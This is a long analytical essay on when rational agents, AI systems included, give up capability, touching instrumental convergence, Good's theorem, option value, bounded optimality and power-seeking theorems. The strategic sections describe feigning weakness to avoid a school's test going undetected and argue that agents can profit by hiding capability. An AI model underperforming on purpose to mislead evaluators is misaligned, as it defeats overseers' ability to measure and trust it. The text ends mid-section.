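# When It Is Rational for Capable Agents to Give Up Capability or Cognition

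## The claim that agents seek capability, and what counts as giving it up

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. An agent values final goals, such as winning at chess or raising children, for their own sake, and values means, such as money, because they help it achieve those goals. Since at least 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used the thesis to predict how advanced systems might behave when nobody knows what they will value, and these writers usually list greater intelligence among the means. On a simple reading, any agent that can become more capable has a reason to do so, and an agent that makes itself less capable is nearly always making a mistake.

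Yet losses of capability are common. Some parasites lost their brains as they evolved, shrews' brains shrink before winter, firms let skills lapse, and engineers remove parts of trained neural networks. "Agent" here covers people, animals, firms and AI systems, as well as animal lineages and trained networks, which the term sometimes fits poorly. Whether these cases count against the thesis that agents seek capability depends on what counts as giving up a capability and on what the thesis's proponents claimed, which was more qualified than most summaries suggest.

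### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

Bostrom (2012) gives the usual formulation in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that later work on power-seeking adds optionality, which means being in a position to reach a larger set of future goals. The usual formulation conflates a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the two and doubts that the second follows from the first, a criticism discussed later with the formal theorems.

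Cognitive enhancement is an agent's improvement of its own intelligence, rationality or knowledge. Bostrom's argument for it is short: better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and better decisions make the agent more likely to get what it wants. For information he can point to a formal result. Let $u$ be the agent's utility, $a$ the action it takes and $I$ what it might learn. The value of learning $I$ is

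$$V(I) = \mathbb{E}_I\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, I]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a],$$

the expected result of deciding well with the information minus the expected result of deciding well without it. This quantity is never negative. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the reason: an agent can always decide to act the same way whatever it learns, so free information takes no option away. Economists call the underlying assumption free disposal. Having an extra resource or option never costs anything, because the agent can leave it unused.

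The formula also shows where the argument can fail. $V(I)$ is zero if nothing the agent might learn would change what it does, and the formula leaves out the resources needed to learn and to store what is learned. Tarsney grants that acquiring information almost always takes some resources. Bostrom lists two further idealisations: that knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself, and that other agents cannot see what this one knows.

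Bostrom builds these limits into the thesis. Which cognitive abilities are useful, he writes, depends on the agent's goals and on its situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of intelligence of its own. This is a case of offloading, the passing of a mental task to another person, a tool or a machine, and Bostrom's word for the agent's attitude to its own knowledge is "indifferent". It takes a cost to turn indifference into a preference for less. If intelligence and knowledge demand time and effort to acquire, or extra storage and processing, the agent may prefer to have less of both. A footnote offers the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock, fixes itself there for good and digests part of its brain; Bostrom adds that academics may have seen something similar in colleagues with tenure. (The real metamorphosis is more complicated, and comes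 up again with the measurements within species.)

An agent may also value ignorance of something for its own sake, or benefit from ignorance when it has to make a commitment that others will believe. Some flaws in reasoning aren't worth fixing either. A clever bookmaker can take money for certain from anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that never bets loses little by leaving them inconsistent, and saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom makes a similar point about goals. If storing part of an agent's goals takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that this part will ever affect a decision, the agent has a reason to discard it.

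He makes his strongest claim about one special case, an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so to shape the future as it likes. Such an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. Restatements tend to omit these conditions. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-improvement among the goals that appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives" unless something counteracts them, and does not mention what it takes to maintain the improvement.

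### Omohundro's resource balance principle

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had reached a similar list five years before Bostrom. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he derives four "drives" (efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity), tendencies a rational system will show unless its goals give it a specific reason to do otherwise. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he argues that any sufficiently powerful AI will want to improve itself, because doing so makes all its later actions more effective. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that an efficiency improvement uses resources only once but benefits the system for the rest of its life. This is true of a faster algorithm, but less obviously so of a larger brain.

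The efficiency drive, however, leads him to a rule under which parts of a system can shrink. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of space $S$. Give $s$ to one and $S-s$ to the other, and write $T_1$ and $T_2$ for their running times, which fall as each gets more room, though by less and less. The system wants to minimise $T_1(s) + T_2(S-s)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

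$$T_1'(s) = T_2'(S-s),$$

so at the best allocation a little more space would speed up each program by the same amount. If it would speed one up more, the system should take space from the other. Omohundro calls the general version the resource balance principle: resources should move between the parts of a system until each part adds the same at the margin to expected utility. He applies it to the sizes of heart and lungs, to the budgets of a company's divisions and to the vocabulary of a language, where words for rarely used concepts drop out.

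Omohundro's derivation assumes that a larger program "never hurts", which is free disposal again. But because $S$ is fixed, giving more space to one program leaves less for the other, even though size itself is harmless. The equation also applies only when both programs receive some space. If the first unit of space given to one program would achieve less than the last unit given to the other, the best allocation gives that program nothing.

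Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* applies the rule to memory, whose sole purpose is to help the system make better decisions later. What the system learned from meeting a tiger deserves full space because it could save the system's life. The system might compress a less important memory or merge it with others into a rough model, and forget one that is less useful still. So the theory included giving things up from the start, in the same talk that claims every rational system will want to improve itself. The two are consistent as long as "improvement" means higher expected utility rather than more capabilities.

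### Capability, its costs, and shedding

A capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not it is doing it now. Cognition is the part of capability that consists in perceiving, learning, remembering and reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference between having and using with a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She cannot serve at the moment, so she lacks what philosophers call the specific ability, but she keeps the general ability that her training gave her. Taking her racquet away costs her an opportunity. Years without practice may cost her the capability. (The encyclopedia reserves "ability" for actions, so that speaking French is an ability and understanding it is not. Capability here includes both.)

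Shedding means losing a capability the agent once had because keeping it is no longer worthwhile. An agent that never acquired the capability has forgone it, which is much harder to observe. Bostrom gives reasons for forgoing when he says that a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped because, for instance, it foresees no use for it or the technology could threaten the superintelligence's own stability.

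Whether a capability is worth keeping depends on three quantities. The upkeep cost is what the agent spends each period to keep the capability, whether or not it is used. The rebuilding cost is what the agent would spend to regain the capability after shedding it. The option value is the value of having the capability available in case it is needed later.

The same loss of capability can save or waste resources, depending on how long the capability isn't needed and how little the agent can use while idle. When food runs out, for example, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn itself into a spore, an inert and very tough cell that has given up growth and must remake much of its machinery before it can grow again. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026) measures the energy used in the whole cycle in molecules of ATP, the cell's energy currency.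 Forming the spore takes about 2.4 billion and reviving it about 6.8 billion, for a total of 9.2 billion. A cell that stays active without growing uses about 1.2 billion an hour, so it reaches that total in 7.7 hours, and in a longer famine the spore uses less energy. If the active cell can cut its upkeep to a tenth, the break-even point moves out to 77 hours.

### Four ways of losing a capability

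An agent may choose to lose capability. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, observe that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough means of acting on it could in principle alter itself, for example by rewriting its own source code. Whether it would want to is an open question. Firms already do something similar when they forget intentionally. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* separates intentional from accidental forgetting in companies and counts "unlearning" among the types that can benefit a firm, while Kluge and Gronau (2018), in *Intentional Forgetting in Organizations*, treat forgetting obsolete routines as a precondition for adopting new ones.

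Natural selection can remove an organ without any animal choosing to lose it, if the organ uses a lot of resources and individuals without it leave more offspring. Omohundro stresses that evolution, unlike planning, does not look ahead and produces rational behaviour only for situations that actually occur. He recalls a male bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. By the same reasoning, selection may remove something a lineage will need in a thousand generations, whereas an agent with foresight would have considered its option value.

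A loss of capability can be the designer's decision rather than the agent's. Engineers, for example, shrink a trained neural network by pruning it (removing weights, neurons or layers), by quantisation (storing its numbers with fewer bits) or by distillation (training a smaller network to imitate its outputs).

A capability can also decay through neglect or chance. Many philosophers hold that a skill takes practice to maintain as well as to acquire. Deskilling, a fall in the skill that workers or a firm hold, usually follows when someone divides, outsources or automates a task. Choice and decay can both be involved, as when a company chooses to automate a task and its employees' skill then fades because they no longer use it.

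In evolution, selection and chance are easy to confuse, because the result looks the same. Many relatives of *Bacillus* have lost the power to form spores. Their ancestors' spore-making genes may have broken down through random mutations that did no harm, or selection may have favoured cells that dropped the genes and saved the energy of copying them. Karakoç and colleagues compare the two with the ratio

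$$\frac{d_{\text{del}}}{d_{\text{sub}}} = \frac{2N_e s}{1-e^{-2N_e s}} \times \frac{U_{\text{del}}}{U_{\text{sub}}},$$

where $d_{\text{del}}$ and $d_{\text{sub}}$ are the rates at which deletions and single-letter changes become permanent in the population, $U_{\text{del}}$ and $U_{\text{sub}}$ the rates at which they arise, $N_e$ the effective population size and $s$ the advantage a deletion brings. With no advantage the first factor equals one, and since single-letter changes arise nearly three times as often, the ratio is about 0.36. For deletions of around a thousand letters, roughly the length of a gene, the energy saved is enough to push it above one. This is a calculation from estimated costs. It establishes that selection could have driven the loss, probably alongside random decay, and that even unused genes carry an upkeep cost large enough to matter.

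A useless capability can last a very long time if it needs little upkeep. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes relaxed selection, under which a trait has stopped helping, from reversed selection, under which it does harm. Californian ground squirrels in places without predatory snakes have kept their anti-snake behaviours, to some degree, for 70,000 to 300,000 years, although their resistance to venom has declined. The paper suggests that a behaviour which appears only when triggered imposes little burden the rest of the time.

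### Five tests for a loss

A case can bear on the thesis only once it is clear that the agent had a real capability to lose. A drop in a test score may reflect a bad test. For AI models, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, since a single failure can come from ambiguous wording or from an error in reading the model's answer. Even consistent failure doesn't always mean that a capability has been lost. The tennis player without her racquet would fail every test of serving that day, although she has not lost her ability to serve.

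The best evidence that a capability was no longer worth keeping compares the measured resources needed to maintain it with a measured fall in its benefit, and allows for option value, the value of keeping it for possible later use. Disuse alone is not enough, as the squirrels show, and neither is disappearance, since chance can remove a capability that was still worth having.

A loss must also serve the agent's own goal to count directly against the idea that agents have reason to keep capability. A distilled network is cheaper for the company that runs it, but this is little evidence of what the network would do if it had goals and a choice. Similarly, a firm may gain from automating a task while the worker's position gets worse. For an evolved lineage, the nearest equivalent of a goal is leaving descendants.

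An agent that can recover a capability has paused it rather than given it up. The spore keeps the genes for everything it has stopped doing and can wake when food returns, but a lineage that has deleted its spore-making genes has no comparable way to recover them. An agent that sheds something it can easily rebuild has given up very little option value, so its choice is weak evidence that it can do without the capability permanently.

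Whether an agent has given up capability also depends on where the freed resources went. Biologists often describe the loss of a useless trait as a trade. *Evidence for stronger discrimination between conspecific and heterospecific mating partners* cites the suggestion that insects that lost flight could put more into reproduction. An agent that puts what it saves on one capability into another has rearranged itself, much as Omohundro's principle recommends, and may be more capable overall than before.

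An agent may also turn the savings into something other than capability. Resources are what an agent has to spend, such as energy, money or computing time. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes in the world, and counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as separate ways of getting more of it. An agent can therefore give up one of these to gain another. Omohundro describes an extreme version that he calls energy encryption. A weak system scrambles its stored energy so that only it can unscramble it, and is ready to throw away the key if a stronger system takes it over. Throwing away the key would leave the weak system unable to use the energy too, but being able to threaten this gives the stronger system a reason to trade with it instead.

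## Theory: when having less capability is the better choice

### Good's theorem and its assumptions

The main argument against shedding is that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the answer further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

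The proof is short. An agent has to pick one act $j$ without knowing which hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and $u_{ij}$ is the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Before choosing, it can make an observation with possible results $E_k$. Write

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

for the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is $E_k$. An agent that chooses now must take the same act in all those cases, whereas one that looks first can take the best act for each result. And

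$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k),$$

because for every result, the best act for that result does at least as well as any act fixed in advance. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a one-dollar bet on a horse at even odds. The bettor gives the horse a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster forecasts a win half the time and is right four times in five. Someone who bets only after a favourable tip expects to make 60 cents per bet, or 30 cents overall, because only half the tips are favourable. If the tipster were useless, the bettor could ignore the tip and be no worse off.

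Good extended the argument to evidence the agent already has. Looking something up in one's own records is also an observation, so an agent never gains by ignoring what it knows if the lookup takes almost no time or effort. Similarly, under free disposal, a new ability can't hurt an agent because the agent can leave it unused. Under these assumptions, an agent would never have a reason to give up knowledge or abilities.

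The theorem holds only under narrow conditions, though. As Ahmed and Salow point out, "free" excludes every cost, including time and lost opportunities. Making the observation must not affect anything that determines how well the acts turn out, so nobody else may react to it. The agent must also update its beliefs correctly, choose the best act, and not value ignorance for its own sake. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first look at a plot summary that names the villain. One can save the theorem by counting the lost suspense as a cost of learning, but the reader still does better not to look.

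In Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample, an agent with blurred perception looks at an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions. She can tell where it points only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she gives "even" a probability of two thirds and is willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, which she loses. If the hand is at an even number, she buys the same bet on odd and loses again. If she had not looked, she would have given each outcome a probability of 50% and declined both bets.

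She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know which three positions her glance has left open. If she did, she could work out that the hand is on the middle one. Whether anyone can have evidence without knowing what it is remains disputed. Looking would also help if she were confident enough in the middle position. The example is strange, but it shows that extra perception is sure to help only an agent that can tell what it has perceived.

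Errors in choosing can do more damage. The paper by Everitt and colleagues on self-modification proved that the option to rewrite itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent, which is free disposal again. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the perfection. Their agent can earn up to one unit of utility per step, discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and may pick acts that fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps in which it could have modified itself, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

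$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the second term is everything there is to lose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss can reach this maximum after about 67 steps. Discounting is what makes it grow. Damage far enough in the future looks smaller than $\varepsilon$ today, so the agent may accept a change that ruins its later self.

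An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals doesn't deteriorate in this way. The result is also a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't suggest that every agent with slightly unreliable judgement would do this badly. Still, such an agent has some reason to give up the power to rewrite itself, provided it can make that one decision correctly.

### A rule for shedding

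Setting imperfect agents aside, the most obvious problem with the argument from free disposal is that keeping a capability uses resources. Suppose upkeep uses resources worth $c$ per period, and in each period there is a chance $p$ that the agent needs the capability and gets a benefit $b$ from having it. Keeping the capability is worthwhile on average if $pb$ exceeds $c$, but if $pb$ is smaller than $c$, the agent loses an average of $c - pb$ per period.

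Keeping the capability may still be right, because the need for it could grow. Let $q$ be the chance per period that the need rises permanently to a level at which the capability is clearly worth having. Let $K$ be the cost of rebuilding the capability, and let the discount factor $d$ be the value today of one unit of benefit next period.

Now compare shedding the capability at once with keeping it for one more period and shedding it then. Waiting costs $c - pb$. If the need rises in the meantime, which has probability $q$, the agent that waited doesn't have to rebuild and saves $K$, worth $dK$ today. If the need doesn't rise, both agents end up in the same position. So the agent should shed the capability when

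$$c - pb > dqK.$$

Until the need rises, the agent faces the same comparison every period, so it should either give up the capability at once or keep it until the need rises. The right-hand side of the comparison is the option value of keeping the capability for one more period.

If upkeep is $c = 2$, the chance of need is $p = 0.1$ and the benefit is $b = 15$, the capability yields 1.5 in an average period and costs 2, a net loss of 0.5. With $d = 0.9$ and $q = 0.05$, the option value is $0.045K$, where $K$ is the cost of rebuilding. The agent should therefore shed the capability only if $K$ is below $0.5/0.045$, or about 11, which is five and a half periods' upkeep. If rebuilding would cost 20, the agent should keep the capability despite the average loss.

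Bostrom's reason for discarding part of a goal is that storing it takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. This is roughly a comparison of $c$ with $pb$. Leaving out $K$ is harmless only if the agent could easily recover the discarded part.

The rule assumes that rebuilding would be worthwhile once the need had risen. Let $H$ be the value of having the capability from that moment on. If $K$ is greater than $H$, the agent won't rebuild, and it loses $H$ by having shed the capability. The general rule therefore replaces $K$ with the smaller of $K$ and $H$. When a loss is irreversible, the rule uses $H$.

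Suppose the chance of need in the example might rise from 0.1 to 0.5. After the rise, the capability would yield $7.5 - 2 = 5.5$ per period, so with a discount factor of 0.9, $H = 55$. An agent that could never rebuild the capability would save 0.5 per period by giving it up but lose $0.045 \times 55$, or about 2.5 per period, in option value, so it should keep the capability. If the loss is irreversible, even a possible rise from 0.1 to 0.21 would be enough to justify keeping it.

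Slow rebuilding has a similar effect, since the agent goes without the capability in the meantime. In the same example, if rebuilding takes two periods after the need has risen, the agent loses 5.5 in the first and 4.95 in the second, in today's terms. The total is nearly 10.5, almost all of the 11 that the agent can bear to lose, before counting what it spends on the rebuilding itself.

The spore-forming bacteria described earlier fit the rule once it includes $F$, the energy used to shut down. With no discounting and no use for the capability in the meantime, shedding is the better choice when $c/q > F + K$. Since $1/q$ is the average wait until the need returns, the average famine has to last longer than $(F+K)/c$. With the energy figures given earlier, that threshold is the same 7.7 hours.

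Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck did much to develop the economic theory of such decisions for firms. It treats a firm's chance to enter or leave a market as a financial option, which can be worth holding even when exercising it today would lose money. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until the price is well above their long-run average cost, and that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. Both habits look like mistakes, but they make sense if the future is uncertain and a firm can't costlessly reverse its decisions.

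The shedding rule produces the same pattern. With $K = 20$, an agent that has the capability should shed it only if $pb$ falls below $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$, which corresponds to a chance of need of about 7%. An agent without it should rebuild only if $pb$ exceeds 4, a chance of about 27%, because it also has to earn the interest on the rebuilding cost, $(1-d)K = 2$. (If the need could also fall again, it should wait for an even higher chance.) Between 7% and 27%, each agent should stay as it is. Two agents with identical goals, costs and prospects can thus differ in what they are able to do, and both be right, because one of them already had the capability. Economists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Because of it, an observer who sees an agent keeping an idle capability can't conclude that the agent would acquire it if it didn't already have it.

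An agent can often mothball a capability instead of keeping or shedding it, as a shipowner can lay up a vessel instead of scrapping it. The agent then pays a reduced upkeep $m$, plus a cost $R$ to bring the capability back. Including what the agent may have to pay later, the cost per period is $c - pb$ for keeping, $m + dqR$ for mothballing and $dqK$ for shedding. If $m$ is 0.1, $R$ is 5 and $K$ is 20, these come to 0.5, about 0.33 and 0.9, so the agent should mothball even though it should never shed.

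This analysis assumes that the agent knows $q$, but an agent that has rarely needed a capability has had little chance to learn how often the need for it returns. With a rebuilding cost of 20, the better choice changes at a $q$ of about 0.028, so the agent would have to distinguish a one-in-twenty chance from a one-in-forty chance, which may take many times forty periods of experience.

### Thinking less on a limited machine

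Cognition has a running cost as well as an upkeep cost, because thinking takes time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists who worked on this problem around 1990, treated each step of reasoning as an action with a price. Let $a_0$ be the act an agent would choose if it stopped thinking now, and $a_C$ the act it would choose after a further computation $C$. The value of the computation is

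$$\mathrm{VOC}(C) = \mathbb{E}[u(a_C)] - \mathbb{E}[u(a_0)] - \text{cost of the time } C \text{ takes}.$$

For an agent that reasons well, the sum of the first two terms is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The third term can outweigh that sum, in which case the agent should stop and act.

Good had himself proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, see a difficulty in applying this to one decision at a time. Working out which thoughts are worth having also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem. So they look for the best program instead of the best thought. A machine can run only certain programs. Write $V(l)$ for the expected utility of running program $l$ on it in the environments it will face. A program $l^*$ is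 bounded-optimal if the machine can run it and

$$V(l^*) \ge V(l) \quad \text{for every program } l \text{ that the machine can run}.$$

A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves, but under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose. A program that searches only a few moves ahead would beat it on any real computer.

How much less a program should think depends on how delay reduces the value of its result. Russell and Subramanian prove that when every second of delay reduces that value by the same amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. They apply this to a machine that sorts mail by reading postcodes with a neural network. A network that takes $t$ seconds has an accuracy of $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. If each second of delay subtracts a tenth of the value of a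 correctly sorted letter, the best network takes 2.4 seconds and reads 89% of postcodes correctly, for a net value of 0.64 of a letter. A network that takes five seconds reads almost 99% correctly, but its net value is 0.49.

Deadlines lead to a different answer. Suppose an agent has three procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and when it does, the agent uses the best answer it has so far. Russell and Subramanian calculate that running all three from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25. Running the middle one alone is worth the same, and running the best one alone is worth only 0.21. The agent could therefore delete its fastest and best procedures without loss, and it should if storing them took any resources it could use elsewhere. But if the deadline could fall at any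 moment in the next twenty seconds, the best procedure would be the one to keep, because it alone would be worth 0.455 and the middle one alone 0.375.

Unpredictable timing is a reason to keep more capability. In the simulated mail sorter, letters arrive at irregular intervals, so a quick network runs first to have an answer ready, and slower ones improve on it if time allows. This series of networks beats the best single network by about 7% at the arrival rate that suits both best, with no additional hardware. The advantage grows as arrival times become more irregular.

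Bounded optimality can justify less reasoning on the machine the agent has, but it is not a reason to want a smaller machine. If a larger computer can run every program that the smaller one can, and just as fast, then the best program on it is at least as good. Free disposal applies to machines as it does to information, unless someone has to pay for the larger machine or its size slows it down. The designer does the optimising. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, so an agent with an optimal program needn't have chosen it or be able to tell that it is optimal.

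### When other agents can see

An agent can also gain from having less capability, even when that capability uses no resources, if others respond to what it can do. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, made this a central idea of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that being able to bind oneself can strengthen one's position in bargaining. If one side visibly makes its own retreat impossible, the other must choose between giving way and a result that is bad for both.

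The game of chicken is the standard illustration. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the driver whose choices are in the rows.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Drive on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver has an advantage over the other, the natural prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between swerving and driving on. When the other driver swerves with probability $s$, the expected payoff is $3s + (1-s) = 1 + 2s$ from swerving and $4s$ from driving on. These are equal at $s = 1/2$, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.

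Now suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. If the other driver sees this, they can get 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so they swerve and the driver without a wheel gets 4. If the other driver doesn't see it, their behaviour doesn't change. The driver without a wheel then gets 4 half the time and 0 half the time, the same average of 2 as before. If both drivers throw their wheels away, both get 0.

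This last possibility matters because the second driver has the same reason to act first. Suppose that before the game each driver decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to throw away the wheel, and that both then see the result. Throwing it away is the better choice only if the other driver keeps theirs, so this is another game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver throws away the wheel two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of $4/3$. Both would have been better off if the steering wheels couldn't come off, and the chance of a crash rises from a quarter to nearly a half.

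Information can do the same kind of harm. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse (2020)* notes that in general games, more information can help or hurt a player because it moves the equilibrium. *Value of information in noncooperative games (2014)* gives the example of two firms that make the same good and choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing, the first produces 6, knowing that the second will then do best to produce 3. The first earns 18, and the second earns only 9 despite having more information. Each version of the game has only one reasonable equilibrium, so the loss doesn't depend on which equilibrium one picks.

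The computer scientist Lior Seeman's *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013) has the clearest treatment of when it is better to have less reasoning ability. Two players each face a large number that they may try to factor. A player who factors it gets 1, a player who leaves the work to the other gets 3, and if neither factors it, both lose 10. Player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't do the job, while player 2 has a quantum computer that can. Player 2 therefore has to factor the number, and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 is also given a free quantum computer, two more equilibria appear, and player 1 gets only 1 in both. The old equilibrium still exists, so the new computer leaves player 1 worse off only if the players end up in one of the new ones. Seeman takes a cautious approach and compares worst cases.

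A second example needs no such assumption. Player 1 chooses between $a_1$ and $b_1$, and $b_1$ is better whatever player 2 does. Player 2's response gives player 1 a payoff of 3. Then a subsidy, or an equivalent reduction in the computation $a_1$ requires, adds 2 to player 1's payoff from $a_1$. Every outcome is now at least as good for player 1 as before, but $a_1$ has become the better choice whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore changes its response, and player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 0, while the joint payoff falls from 4 to 2.

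The same logic explains some free riding. Seeman describes two students who share the credit for ten questions but can't coordinate. One finds the last three too hard to be worth answering. The stronger student does all ten, and the weaker gets full credit without doing any work. If the weaker student improved, there would be an equilibrium in which that student did all the work.

Weakness can also help both sides at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When perfectly rational players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, they defect throughout. Defection in the last round can't be punished later, so both players defect then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists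 if the players are machines with limited memory. Russell and Subramanian class this as a bounded optimality result in which the limit is on memory rather than time.

Two conditions limit when having less capability helps a player strategically. First, the other players must know about the change. According to Seeman, Neyman also showed that new information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff if the others are unaware of it. Second, the players must have some interest in common. In chicken, for example, the threat of a crash works only because both drivers want to avoid one. In a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same total, one player's gain is the other's loss, and Seeman proves that raising a player's payoffs in every outcome can't make that player worse off. This result still holds if one player also bears costs that don't benefit the other, but not if both do.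 In Seeman's example where both do, lower costs reduce a player's payoff from 2.5 to 2. The strategic case for having less capability is therefore weakest in pure conflict and applies mainly to bargaining, shared work and standoffs.

### Binding actions and keeping the intelligence

A natural objection is that the driver gave up more than necessary. The other driver responds to the certainty that this car will go straight on, so a driver who could commit to that in another way would get the same payoff of 4 and keep the steering wheel. More generally, a more capable agent can commit to doing whatever a less capable one would do. If others can see the commitment as clearly as they would see the inability, they will respond in the same way, and the agent keeps its ability for other occasions.

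The example of the two manufacturers supports this, because the second firm gains more from commitment than from ignorance. It could recover its profit of 16 by not looking at the first firm's output. It could also look but bind itself to produce 4 regardless, and the first firm's best response would again be 4. If it instead bound itself to produce 6, the first firm would produce 3 and the second would earn 18.

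Bostrom suggests that an artificial agent could make such commitments by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify that it has done so. Agents that can change their goals flexibly and openly could enforce deals among themselves this way without becoming less intelligent. In a footnote on a related problem, he adds that an agent might not have to change its goals if it chose at each moment to act as if it had. That is enough when only the agent's own conduct matters, but a rival would see that the agent remains free to stop acting that way at the crucial moment.

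The objection therefore succeeds only if the agent can make a binding promise and others can check it. Others can easily check that a steering wheel is missing, but not that a driver has a policy of never swerving. Intelligence makes such a policy harder to believe, since a clever agent is more likely to find a way out of its own commitment. In the factoring game, if player 1 refuses the quantum computer, player 2 does not have to trust a promise. If player 1 instead accepts it and promises not to use it, player 2 has to believe that promise with 10 at stake, knowing that player 1 would rather break it than lose 10 as well.

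Pretending to be less able takes less sacrifice than either, and Seeman shows that it can leave an agent better off. A school wants to put its fast and moderate students in an honours class and its slow students in a regular class. It gives them a ten-question test, rewards each correct answer with an hour off, and admits anyone with seven correct answers to the honours class. The moderate students could answer all ten, but for them the extra hours off aren't worth the effort of the honours class. They therefore answer only six and end up with a utility of 106, instead of the 101 they would have got by answering honestly. The school never finds out, because nobody it admitted to the honours class fails.

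If agents can profit by feigning weakness, others have reason to doubt apparent weakness and to test it. When a driver in a game of chicken only hides the steering wheel, the other driver may keep going to see what happens. Actually losing a capability can therefore be more convincing than pretending to, provided others can verify the loss. The loss also outlasts the occasion that made it useful, so the agent has to weigh the gain against everything else it might have done with the capability, and against $K$. An agent that can open its workings to inspection seldom has to give up capability, because others can read its commitments directly, but one whose workings nobody can read may have no better evidence of its commitment than the missing capability.

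## Theory: what the power-seeking theorems assume about cost

Later writers tried to prove what Bostrom and Omohundro had argued informally. Their theorems concern resources, options and power, and cover cognition at most as a special case. The two best-known sets of results also assume free disposal, an assumption that matters for any agent with limited resources.

### Resources that never hurt

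*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. The agent acts in every region at each step, and its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. It divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Resources include technology as well as matter and energy, so the term covers many capabilities.

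A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that gives back every resource it uses and also produces something new. The paper's example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin with. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region. Let $u$ be the best it could achieve elsewhere without any resources, and suppose a cheap lunch in that region would provide the resources for a plan worth more than $u$. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, and the region's best and worst states differ in value by $\Delta$, the same holds when the plan is worth more than $u + \Delta$.

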